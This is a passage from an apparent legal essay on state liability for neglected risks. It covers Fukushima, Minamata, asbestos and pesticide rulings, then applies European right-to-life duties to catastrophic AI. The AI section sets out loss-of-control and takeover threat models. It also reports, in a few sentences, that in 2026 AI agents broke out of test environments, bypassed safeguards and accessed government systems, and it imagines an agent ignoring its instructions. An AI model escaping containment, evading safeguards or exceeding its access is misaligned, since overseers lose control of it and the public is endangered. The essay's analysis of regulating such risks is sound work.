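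Thousands of evacuees sued both TEPCO and the state. Before the Supreme Court ruled on the state's liability, lower courts had decided 23 of about 30 cases, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. Twelve rulings held both the state and TEPCO negligent, and eleven held only TEPCO liable. In one of the twelve, the Sendai High Court held in September 2020 that by the end of 2002 the minister could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the site.

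The Supreme Court of Japan overturned that ruling in *2021(Ju)342* on 17 June 2022. Japanese plants had relied on keeping the sea off the site, with seawalls if necessary, and the majority found that experts at the time had not generally considered this insufficient. It concluded that if the minister had acted on the 2002 assessment, the order would have been for a seawall high enough for the estimated tsunami, and TEPCO would have built it mainly on the south-eastern side. But the real tsunami was far larger and also came over the eastern side, where the estimated one would not have reached the level of the site. The majority thought an accident would "still be a substantial possibility", in a translation by JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association, and therefore held that the state had not caused the disaster.

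Three judges formed the majority and Mamoru Miura dissented. Fukutake summarises his opinion in *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees*. She was the lead lawyer for one group of evacuees, so her account is partisan, but it sets out his argument clearly. Miura considered the 2002 assessment reliable enough to base regulation on, and thought that the technical standards required protection against the most severe foreseeable tsunami, however rare. Besides a seawall, another available precaution was to make doors and wall openings watertight. Engineers in Japan and abroad already knew how to do this, and it might have protected the emergency power supply. Fukutake adds that two other Japanese plants had already made some of their buildings and equipment rooms watertight.

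Miura has the better argument about what a careful regulator would have done. The majority defined the minister's duty by the industry's usual practice. On that reasoning, if every company relies on a single safeguard, the regulator can assume that it would have ordered only that safeguard, so the industry's shared neglect of a danger also protects the regulator. The majority is more persuasive on hindsight, because knowing that water reached the generators makes it easy to assume that the minister would have ordered whatever would have kept it out. Even so, the estimated tsunami would have put more than two metres of water beside the buildings, so the regulator had a reason to consider watertight doors without knowing how large the real one would be.

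Oddly, the majority's test also gives a regulator more protection the further a disaster exceeds the forecast, because it becomes easier to argue that precautions based on the forecast would have failed. Catastrophes often exceed forecasts, because people prepare for the ones they expect. The European Court of Human Rights might have been more receptive to the evacuees, because its "real prospect" standard is more lenient.

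The majority decided the case on causation. It described the 2008 estimate as reasonable but never decided whether the minister should have acted on it. The government therefore read too much into the ruling when it took it to mean, as JAIF reports, that its failure to use its powers was not illegal. Other judges have disagreed about the same evidence. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that the assessment had "considerable scientific reliability" and held former TEPCO executives liable in a shareholder lawsuit. The Tokyo High Court later overturned the award of 13 trillion yen because it considered the tsunami unforeseeable, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. In March 2022 the Supreme Court upheld an order for TEPCO itself to pay damages of 1.4 billion yen to about 3,700 people, as Malay Mail's *Japan's top court says govt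 not responsible for Fukushima damage* (2022) reports.

### Minamata disease and asbestos in Japan

The same Supreme Court had previously held the state liable for slower harms. From the 1930s until 1968, a chemical factory in Minamata, in southern Japan, discharged mercury into the sea. People who ate the local fish suffered severe damage to the nervous system, and doctors officially reported the disease in 1956. In October 2004 the Supreme Court held that by late 1959 the state had enough information to identify organic mercury as the cause and the factory as its probable source. It ruled that the state should have used its powers under two water pollution laws to restrict the discharge by the end of that year.

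In October 2014 the Court ruled for workers from small asbestos textile factories in Sennan, near Osaka. It found that by 1958 officials knew how serious asbestos disease was among such workers, and that practical ventilation equipment was available. The state did not require factories to install it until 1971. The Court held the state liable for those thirteen years but rejected complaints about other measures, such as stricter dust limits.

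In both rulings the Court applied a test that favours the state. Officials normally have discretion over when to use their powers, and a failure to use them is unlawful only if it is extremely unreasonable given the statute's purpose and the circumstances. The victims met this test because people were already falling ill and an obvious remedy existed. Before the Fukushima disaster, the state had only a forecast of an earthquake.

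Causation was also easier to prove. Mercury and asbestos do more harm the longer exposure lasts, so even a late or imperfect precaution would have spared some people. By contrast, a seawall that is two metres too low may prevent no flood damage at all. If liability depends on whether the accident would have happened anyway, a state is more likely to be liable for gradual poisoning than for a sudden disaster, even if it neglected both in the same way.

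### The French duty to stay informed

French administrative courts are stricter about a regulator's ignorance. In March 2004 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, decided four cases about workers who had died or fallen ill after breathing asbestos. It held that the authorities responsible for safety at work must keep themselves informed of the dangers workers face. They must then use current scientific knowledge, and further studies if needed, to take the most appropriate measures to limit those dangers and if possible eliminate them.

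France had no specific limits on asbestos dust at work until 1977, although scientists had recognised the danger long before. The Conseil d'État held the state liable for this delay, and for failing after 1977 to investigate whether the new limits protected workers adequately. A regulator therefore cannot defend itself by saying that nobody sent it the evidence. The duty to investigate resembles the wider meaning of "ought to have known" that Lord Phillips thought the Strasbourg court had not intended, but the French judges stated it as a separate duty.

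In September 2025 the administrative court of appeal in Paris applied similar thinking to pesticide authorisation. Five environmental associations had sued the state over damage to wildlife, soil and water. They argued that the agency that authorises pesticides did not use the latest science to assess them, particularly their effects on species they are not meant to kill. In 2023 a lower court had found the state at fault but had not accepted that flaws in the assessments caused the damage. The court of appeal accepted that they did, held the state liable for ecological harm and ordered it to assess pesticides properly and, where necessary, to re-examine existing authorisations within 24 months.

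The Paris judges required the agency to repeat its work with a better method, but they did not ban any product or decide what the result should be. The judges in *Taşkın* similarly insisted on a proper procedure without deciding whether the mine was safe. The Paris order covers licences that companies already hold, which makes it unusually useful against slow harm. The case also relied on associations, which could sue over damage to nature without finding an individual victim. The state can appeal to the Conseil d'État on points of law, so the judgment may not be final.

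### Why common-law courts resist

English judges start from the rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger. A passer-by who watches a child drown in a shallow pond commits no tort unless he pushed her in. Lawyers distinguish making matters worse from failing to confer a benefit, and they apply this distinction to public bodies as well as private people. A statute that gives an authority the power to protect the public does not by itself give victims a claim when the authority fails to use that power.

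The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). In March 2014 a driver skidded on black ice, called the emergency services and tried to warn other motorists while he waited. The police put up a warning sign while they dealt with the accident, then removed it and left the ice untreated. Soon afterwards another car skidded at the same place and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, killing both drivers. Tindall's widow argued that the police had made the road more dangerous, because the first driver stopped warning people after they arrived. The Court dismissed her claim without a trial. The police neither knew nor ought to have known about the first driver's warnings, so they had merely failed to improve the situation.

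The rule against liability for failing to prevent harm has exceptions, such as where an authority has assumed responsibility for someone or has sufficient control over the source of the danger. People living near a licensed site might also argue that granting a licence does not fit neatly into either causing harm or failing to prevent it, since the company could not lawfully have created the danger without the licence. English courts have sometimes agreed, but an inspector who passes one faulty machine is easier to sue than a regulator that supervises an industry loosely for years. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. But in *Yuen Kun Yeu v Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1987), the Privy Council rejected a claim by people who had lost their savings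 in a licensed company, partly because the regulator did not control the company's daily business.

American law reaches a similar result by statute. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the federal government for negligence, except over a "discretionary function". Congress did not want judges to second-guess policy choices through lawsuits for damages. *United States v Varig Airlines* (1984) arose from a fire on an airliner, after which 124 people died. Aviation officials had certified the airliner without checking every part, because they had chosen to use their limited staff for spot checks. The Supreme Court applied the exception and barred the claims.

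*Berkovitz v United States* (1988) marks the exception's limit. In 1979 a two-month-old baby, Kevan Berkovitz, swallowed a dose of oral polio vaccine and caught polio from it, which left him almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required, and had later approved the release of a batch that did not meet safety standards. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue. It set out two steps:

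- The exception does not apply if a statute, regulation or policy prescribes a specific course of action, because the official then has no choice to make.
- If the official does have a choice, the exception protects only decisions based on considerations of public policy.

A regulator can therefore be liable for breaking a precise rule, but usually not for weighing a danger badly. In *United States v Gaubert* (1991), the US Supreme Court widened this protection by presuming that officials who exercise discretion are following policy. Tying liability to precise rules suits routine licensing, where legislators can specify which tests an applicant must supply, but it offers little to victims of a new hazard that no rule yet covers. It may also discourage an agency from binding itself with precise rules, since breaking one could expose it to a lawsuit.

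### Knowledge, discretion and causation

An example shows how much these systems differ. Suppose government scientists report that a strong earthquake could rupture the tanks at a licensed chemical plant. The regulator files the report and does nothing. Eight years later, an earthquake stronger than the one in the report destroys the tanks and kills people nearby.

The regulator would have difficulty arguing that it did not know of the risk everywhere except perhaps in the United States, where its knowledge matters less than whether a rule required it to act. Even if the report had never reached the regulator, a French court would probably ask why it had not looked for the evidence. A German court would also expect it to consider the views of a minority of scientists, provided they had explained how the tanks might fail.

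Discretion would protect the regulator most in the common-law systems. English judges would probably find no duty of care, and American judges would treat the decision to do nothing as a policy choice unless a rule required an earthquake test. In Japan the victims could overcome the regulator's discretion by showing that its inaction was extremely unreasonable. In France they would have to show fault but would not need to identify a rule the regulator had broken. These systems differ as much over who should pay for bad regulation as over how bad it was. A common-law court may well think the regulator behaved deplorably and still leave the victims to sue the company.

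Even if the claim overcomes the other obstacles, it might fail on causation. After the Fukushima judgment, the Japanese state would argue that stronger tanks built to withstand the earthquake forecast in the report would have ruptured anyway. An applicant who challenges the licence before the earthquake avoids this problem because no accident has yet exceeded the forecast, but she has to show that the plant does not meet the legal standard of safety.

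This suggests that the evacuees of Fukushima might have had their strongest case in 2008, if Japanese courts had applied the standard from *Kalkar*. A 20% chance of an earthquake somewhere along the trench in thirty years is about 0.7% a year. Even if only one such earthquake in ten had threatened the plant, the annual chance of a threatening earthquake would have been about 700 times the one-in-a-million ceiling that German experts used for a major release, though not every flood would have caused a release of that kind. Government experts had published the assessment, and it described a plausible mechanism, which the complainant in the collider case could not do. But TEPCO had not shared its calculation of a 15.7-metre wave with the people who needed it to bring a lawsuit.

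## Applying the European test to catastrophic AI harms

The neighbours of Mühleberg and the evacuees of Fukushima could identify the regulator that had allowed the reactors to run. The United Kingdom has no such regulator for frontier AI, because companies do not need a licence to develop or release a model there. People who fear an AI catastrophe therefore have to argue that the state is neglecting a danger it knows about, or that it should have made rules by now.

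### The legal position of frontier AI

On 14 September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report on AI, which its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* summarises. The committee found that British laws apply to AI mainly when somebody uses a system, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. Regulators have no power to test a system before its release, or to block one they consider too dangerous. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, has no statutory powers. It cannot demand access to a model before or after release, as Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* points out.

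Voluntary access has already proved unreliable. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The Joint Committee wants Parliament to create something close to a licensing system. Under the proposals listed in Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, companies would need prior approval for AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a new oversight body could prohibit a launch or order a system off the market. Developers of powerful models would have to submit them to AISI for testing. The committee would also ban the development of very powerful systems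 that might escape human control. The European Union's AI Act already bans some uses of AI, such as certain subliminal techniques, and the committee recommended similar bans for Britain.

A second parliamentary report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November. It concluded that the United Kingdom has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and identified ten gaps. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee proposed a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment.

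The government was due to answer the Joint Committee by 14 November (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, *AI & Human Rights*, 2026). The deadline passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. A private member's bill on artificial superintelligence is before Parliament, but such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

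The government has instead amended its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and commentators disagree about what this does. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. Miller's *Cyber security* describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The narrower description fits the government's stated purpose better. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment, tabled on 19 October, is meant to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent their recurrence, and secondary legislation will follow. The Bill was still not law at the start of December.

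### The Council of Europe's convention and handbook

The Council of Europe has also written a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Britain has signed but not ratified it, and it had not entered into force when Mondaq described it in autumn 2026. It requires states to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, beforehand and repeatedly throughout a system's life. This duty is more explicit than anything in the European Convention on Human Rights.

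Until the new treaty binds Britain, claimants can use it only to support an argument based on the older one. The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, part of a handbook on AI, helps them a little. It cites *Osman* as authority that states may have to take operational steps against foreseeable risks, and adds that positive obligations "may require" states to assess and mitigate the risks of AI systems. The handbook does not bind the European Court of Human Rights, and "may" leaves open when the obligation arises.

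The Council of Europe also cites *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), in which the Court said that states claiming a pioneering role in new technologies bear a "special responsibility" to balance a technology's benefits against people's rights. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considers Britain a world leader in AI security research, but it would be odd to hold a state to a stricter standard because it studies a danger more carefully than others do.

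### An attack, a loss of control and gradual harm

A court's answer would depend on how AI might kill people. In an AI-assisted attack, criminals or a hostile state use a model to disable hospitals or make a biological weapon. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they cannot stop it. Gradual harm builds up over time, without a single attacker or moment of failure. For example, hospitals and power companies might come to rely on AI systems that their staff can no longer check or replace, until a fault that would once have been minor kills thousands of people.

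The attack comes closest to *Osman*, where the danger was a third party's crime. The Strasbourg court has since applied the operational duty in cases involving rubbish tips and psychiatric patients, so a claim about the other two should not fail merely because there is no criminal.

### What the state knows

Ministers would struggle to deny that they had been warned about AI-assisted attacks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for attack methods and biological weapons. The National Cyber Security Centre expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states, according to IT Pro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. In late November an attack disrupted the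 Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said the attackers had used AI tools.

The state also knows that humans could lose control of AI. During 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments, bypassed safeguards and accessed government systems. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI which improves itself without human direction would be a dangerous tipping point, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records. AISI had briefed him on the growing risks in a letter, which he asked it to publish. The police who dealt with Paul Paget-Lewis received no warning nearly as direct from their own experts.

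But these warnings are general. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that AISI believes, without being certain, that on the present course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. This describes a type of danger, while the operational duty usually requires knowledge of a particular one. An official who reads AISI's letter does not learn which model might escape, or when.

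The missing details may well be in the developers' files. Companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can evade its controls, and the company does not tell AISI. Whether the government ought to have known of the results depends on which of Lord Phillips's two readings a court adopts. The claimant could argue that a diligent state would have obtained them. The government could reply that AISI had no power to demand them, but the claimant could then ask why Parliament never gave it that power. In *Cannavacciuolo* the Court refused to let Italy benefit from ignorance that its own inaction had prolonged.

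Officials know least about gradual harm. The Joint Committee's report describes some dangers that have already begun, mainly discrimination, loss of privacy and people's inability to challenge automated decisions. These can ruin lives but seldom cause death, so they fall mostly outside the right to life. Privacy International told the committee that AI should be treated as infrastructure that creates new dependencies. A government that had heard only this evidence could reasonably say it had not been warned that people might die.

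### Whether the risk is real

A real risk must be objectively well founded and, after *Rabone*, more than remote or fanciful. The risk of some kind of AI-assisted attack easily meets that test. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, and Burnham said it had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

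However, evidence that an attack is likely does not show that a catastrophe is likely. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions took some of its services offline, which is far less serious than killing people on the scale of a population. A claimant who wants the operational duty to cover a catastrophe needs evidence about the worst attacks, such as the release of an engineered disease or a long shutdown of the electricity supply. Statistics about ordinary hacking show that attackers are willing and that AI helps them, but provide little evidence about whether they could cause so much more harm.

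Unlike the complainant in the Large Hadron Collider case, someone complaining about a loss of control over AI could rely on the government's own experts and on incidents in which AI agents had already violated their restrictions. She could also describe a plausible mechanism, since a system that can improve itself may outgrow the tests designed for it. No natural process offers reassurance about AI as cosmic rays did about the collider. Under the German standard, she would probably have substantiated a danger that the state must examine.

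The claimant's position is weaker under *Osman* and *Rabone* because she cannot say how likely the disaster is. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that AISI is "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress. The psychiatrists in *Rabone* could put a figure on the risk for each day of Melanie Rabone's leave. A judge who asks for comparable evidence about AI will get widely differing opinions, and may conclude that the risk is possible but not yet well founded. That conclusion would treat an unknown probability as a low one, but it is still the most likely outcome because the claimant bears the burden of proof.

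A claim based on gradual harm would probably fail at this stage, because the harm depends on a long series of decisions by many organisations, any of which could still change course.

### Whether the risk is immediate

British judges call a risk immediate if it is present and continuing. A hospital whose network is full of old weaknesses faces such a risk from hostile states, even if the attack comes next year, because the weaknesses and the attackers already exist. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, attributes many of these weaknesses to years of neglect and a failure to adopt basic protections, according to IT Pro. The risk of an attack with a biological weapon is harder to call immediate unless intelligence suggests that somebody is trying to make one.

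Lawyers could say that the risk of a loss of control is already present, like a worker's daily exposure to asbestos, because the dangerous activity is the development of frontier AI, which is already happening. Or they could say that the danger will begin only when someone builds a model that people cannot control, in which case the risk resembles that of a chemical works that nobody has built yet. The government's words support the second description, since Burnham said that the world *could be approaching* a moment when AI develops with little or no human involvement.

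The second description also seems more accurate. Each breath of asbestos dust adds to a worker's risk, while training an ordinary model does not bring anyone measurably closer to death. But under that description the duty, which requires an immediate risk, could arise when no measure would work. If AISI's worry is correct, the ability to control AI may fall behind just as the danger becomes apparent. In *Osman*, by contrast, the police could still have arrested Paget-Lewis the day after he made his intentions plain.

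The immediacy requirement suits gradual harm even less. In the hospital example, nobody's life is in danger during the early years, when it would be cheap to keep enough trained staff to work without AI. The risk becomes immediate only after those staff have left. By then, the operational duty might require the state to keep the systems running, because switching them off would kill people too.

### Who is in danger

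The authorities can sometimes identify the people an attack threatens. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC's Early Warning service told 8,500 organisations that attackers might have compromised their systems. If one of these were a hospital with patients on ventilators, the group at risk would be smaller and better defined than the schoolchildren in *Tagayeva*, because officials would know which building was at risk. An operational duty to those patients seems quite plausible. An infectious biological weapon, by contrast, could threaten anyone.

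A catastrophic loss of control also threatens everybody, so a claimant would have to rely on *Mastromatteo* and the duty to protect society in general from violent prisoners. An AI agent that has broken out of its test environment is arguably a similar source of danger. The comparison fails because Italy had custody of the prisoners, whereas a private company holds the model and the British state may never have seen it.

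### Powers the state has and lacks

*Osman* requires only measures within the authorities' powers. The British state can take many measures against an attack because it runs or regulates many of the likely targets. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the state has cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight, and that its staff have repaired more than 400 software flaws they found using frontier AI. The government could cite these figures as evidence that it was acting, but a claimant whose hospital had waited a year for a repair could also cite them as evidence that officials can work much faster.

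The state can do much less about a loss of control. Burnham has pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the risks and asked AI companies to be transparent, but the companies could lawfully refuse. According to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026), in September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. Until Parliament grants such powers, a claim under the operational duty will probably fail on this point, even if the claimant has proved everything else.

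New powers would solve only part of the problem, because companies with headquarters in the United States and China develop most of the strongest models. A ban on selling a model in Britain would not contain one that escaped from a data centre in California. Officials also could not recall an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to download and run. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could regulate what it does there. That would remove part of the risk even if one uncontrolled system anywhere would be enough to cause a disaster, as in the example of the twenty virus laboratories.

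Measures against gradual harm are the easiest to find. For example, a health minister already has the power to require hospitals to practise working without their AI systems, and the cost is modest. But she has no duty to use that power unless the risk is real and immediate.

### A 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths

An invented example shows what a test centred on individuals can miss. Suppose that AI gives a country of 68 million people a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills one million of them. These figures are not an estimate of the real danger. On average they amount to 1,000 deaths a year:

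- 1,000,000 deaths × 1/1,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year;
- 1,000 ÷ 68,000,000 = a personal risk of about 1 in 68,000 a year;
- 1 − (999/1,000)³⁰ = a chance of about 3% that the disaster happens within 30 years.

Each resident's risk looks small. Melanie Rabone's 5% risk on her first day at home was 3,400 times as high as a resident's risk over a whole year. The neighbours of the chemical store described earlier had a 1-in-5,000 chance of dying each year, nearly 14 times the residents' risk. A judge who ranked these cases by the danger to each claimant would therefore put the AI disaster last.

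The ranking changes if the judge considers the risk of the disaster instead of the risk to an individual. The probability of the AI disaster in the example is 1,000 times the one-in-a-million limit that German experts used for a major release from a reactor. The AI disaster would probably also kill far more people than such a release, and no German authority could license a reactor with those figures.

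*Osman* does not make clear which probability counts. Paragraph 116 refers to a risk to the life of an identified individual or individuals, which suggests each person's own probability of dying. But in *Tagayeva* the Court asked whether an attack on some school was a real risk, and treated everyone at the celebrations as the group in danger, without working out each child's chance of being in the school that the militants chose. By the same reasoning, the relevant figure in the example would be 1 in 1,000. That is still far below 5%, and *Tagayeva* concerned a plot that was already under way, so the argument might not succeed. This approach would at least prevent the risk from being treated as smaller merely because more people share it.

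Personal risk also varies oddly with population. In a country of 6.8 million people, the same million deaths would give each resident a risk of 1 in 6,800. The disaster would look ten times as serious to a judge, although the same number of people would die.

Personal risk can also be the same whether a million people might die at once or a smaller number die every year. If faulty AI systems killed exactly 1,000 patients every year, each resident's risk would again be about 1 in 68,000. Lawyers could use the bodies, grieving families and statistics to build a case like the one about the waste in Campania. With the sudden disaster, there is a 97% chance that thirty years would pass without a death, and so without any such evidence.

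A modest precaution could save many lives. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, mandatory testing that lowered its annual chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,250 would save an expected 200 lives a year. Under *Osman*, a court might never get as far as considering that benefit.

### Whether Article 2 applies before anyone dies

People who complain before a disaster must also show that Article 2 applies to them, which normally requires a real and imminent risk to their lives. A patient on a ventilator in a hospital under attack would meet that test. Most other people would fail it because they could not show that an attack was close to them in space or time.

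The threat of losing control is serious, but the definition in *KlimaSeniorinnen* also requires the threat to be "sufficiently ascertainable". The Grand Chamber had decades of mortality data and the findings of the IPCC, while AISI describes its own view of AI as highly uncertain. But the Court adapted the test to climate change because of the risk of irreversible harm, and that reason applies at least as well to a system that nobody can switch off. A claimant would have to persuade the Court to extend the adaptation to a danger that lacks comparable scientific evidence. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court declined to apply the climate rules on associations even to toxic waste.

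Article 8 is the more promising route, since after *Taşkın* an official assessment of the danger can take the place of imminence. AISI's letter is an official warning about significant harm, but it does not link that harm to any particular person's home or health. Everyone in the country is equally exposed, so the applicant may also fail to show that she is a victim. Victim status is easier to show for gradual harm, at least once the harm has begun. For example, a woman whose treatment was delayed because her hospital could not work after its AI system failed can describe exactly what happened to her.

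### The absence of rules

The framework duty suits frontier AI much better than the operational duty, because the complaint is that rules are missing. Two parliamentary committees have found that Britain lacks most of the rules for frontier AI that *Öneryıldız* requires for a dangerous activity. The same duty could also cover an attack, a loss of control and gradual harm, since all three depend partly on what developers may build and release unchecked.

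The government would have some reasonable answers. Most uses of AI endanger nobody, so frontier AI is less obviously a dangerous activity than storing methane beside houses. Sector regulators already control medical devices and power stations that contain AI. The margin of appreciation is wide in technical fields, and ministers could argue that they have chosen to act through AISI's voluntary testing, more spending on cyber defence and an international agreement. They could add that a law passed too early might be wrong. They would also say that, on the narrow reading of *Öneryıldız*, the lack of a rule has not yet exposed anyone to a real and immediate risk.

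The last answer is the strongest, but its success depends on a point the Court has not settled. The argument about method is weaker. A state may choose between adequate methods, but voluntary testing cannot be adequate supervision if a developer or another country's government can end it. The Prime Minister's warning further weakens the defence. The Court judged Turkey by its own waste regulations and Switzerland by its own calculations, and it would no doubt quote a head of government who had called AI a dangerous tipping point. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reports that Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee, has said that waiting to see what happens will only make the state slow to notice the growing risks.

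Judges would still struggle to say what Britain must do. The court in *KlimaSeniorinnen* could use a temperature goal and a carbon budget. For AI, nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, which is the first of ten gaps identified by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Without such a limit, a court would find it hard to rule that the state has allowed too much risk.

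A claimant should therefore make the narrower complaint that AISI has no legal right of access to frontier models. Both *Cannavacciuolo* and *Greenpeace Nordic* put the duty to assess a danger first, and Britain cannot assess a frontier model properly if the developer may refuse to hand it over. Judges could rule on this complaint without deciding how dangerous AI is or which models to ban. The complaint would also be consistent with the Council of Europe's view that states may have to assess the risks.

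Such a complaint would probably have to go to Strasbourg. The Human Rights Act 1998, which lets people rely on the Convention in British courts, binds public authorities and not private developers. Claimants also cannot use the Act to challenge a failure to introduce legislation. Even in Strasbourg, the applicant would need to satisfy the rules on victim status.

### Concrete suspicions about a developer

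The special duty of diligence would be useful if Britain licensed frontier AI. Suppose a developer held a licence on condition that it contained its models during testing, and one of its agents then broke into another company's network. Even if nobody could show a real and immediate risk to life, the regulator would have a concrete reason to doubt that the developer still met the conditions, just as the police in Kauhajoki had reason to doubt the student. If the Court extended *Kotilainen* beyond firearms, the regulator would have to act, for example by suspending the tests until it had inspected the developer's controls.

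An AI system without a licence has no licence conditions to doubt. *Svrtan* does not fill this gap, because Croatia had banned the rifle and its police neglected to enforce the ban, whereas a company that runs a poorly contained model in Britain may be breaking no specific AI law. For now, the duty could apply most naturally to the state's own AI systems. A hospital trust that caught an AI agent ignoring its instructions and left it in control of medicines would be much like the police force in *Gorovenky and Bugara*, which broke its own rules by giving an officer a gun.

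Perversely, a state therefore takes on a duty to act on suspicion if it licenses frontier AI, but avoids that duty if it leaves the industry unregulated. The framework duty ought to remove this advantage, since a state should not escape responsibility by refusing to regulate, but it does so only if the Court accepts that the duty can arise before the danger is immediate. The duty to act on suspicion would also be more useful against some of the three kinds of harm than others. A model's escape from a test environment would warn the regulator about a particular developer, as would evidence that a company sells its models to known criminals. Gradual harm may come with no such warning, because every company involved could be obeying its licence.

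## Arguments for and against another threshold

A court applying the existing European tests to a possible AI catastrophe would probably reject the claim before considering how many people might die. Some lawyers think international law already sets a lower threshold for dangers on that scale. Others concede that it does not, but want judges or legislatures to create one. Critics doubt that any public body can act sensibly on a danger whose existence experts still dispute.

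### An argument from precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make an ambitious case that the duty already exists. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the probability is not zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it applies beyond environmental protection.
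3. The principle obliges states to act against such a threat, and does not merely permit them to.
4. The right to life in human rights treaties includes this obligation.
5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI, including development by private companies.

The first step is a modest claim, since a probability can be tiny without being zero. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists, not just about how likely it is. That disagreement makes the later steps harder to support, because many of the legal authorities they cite concern pollution that everyone agrees can do harm. The AI agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 are only weak evidence about extinction, which would require much more to go wrong.

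### Whether precaution is general international law

A rule that has become customary law or a general principle binds states generally, whatever treaties they have signed. The authorities that Druzin and colleagues collect disagree on whether precaution has reached that status. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel, ruling on Europe's treatment of genetically modified products, noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw "a trend towards" making the precautionary approach customary law, which implies that it was not yet customary law. The Tribunal went further in 2024, advising that states must apply the approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases, but it was interpreting a treaty about the sea.

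AI also falls outside environmental protection, the field in which the precautionary principle began. Druzin and colleagues respond by pointing to public health. A WTO agreement lets governments adopt provisional food safety measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient, and a European Union court has extended the principle from the environment to health and consumer safety. However, the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle covered only the environment. The WTO's Appellate Body had said in 1998 that outside environmental law the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation".

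Druzin and colleagues also argue that precaution was always meant to protect people, because the Rio Declaration places human beings at the centre of its concerns. This is their weakest point, since road traffic laws also protect people and nobody would apply them to medicines. The health authorities support their case better, but more for some risks than for others. An engineered disease is a danger to public health whether or not AI helped to make it, so a claim about an AI-assisted biological attack is much closer to existing law than one about a loss of control.

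### Permission and obligation

The Rio Declaration rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction but does not specify what a government must do. The best authority for an actual obligation is the 2011 opinion on states that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed. Under that opinion, a sponsoring state fails in its duty of diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Sponsoring a miner is much like licensing one, so this passage applies unusually well to regulators.

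Many of the other authorities permit precaution but do not require it. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government setting its health policy may rely on a respected minority of scientists. The European Union's Court of Justice has accepted restrictions on products while studies remain inconclusive. A government that restricted a frontier model could use these rulings to defend itself against a trading partner, but they offer almost no help to a citizen whose government refuses to restrict anything.

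The most demanding version of precaution would make developers prove that their products are safe. Druzin and colleagues favour this but admit that it has too little international support. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. In a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, Judge Weeramantry gave a good reason to reverse it, which is that whoever creates the danger usually holds the information about it. However, a legislature can get the same result without international law, by requiring developers to hold a licence.

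### Reasonably foreseeable threats

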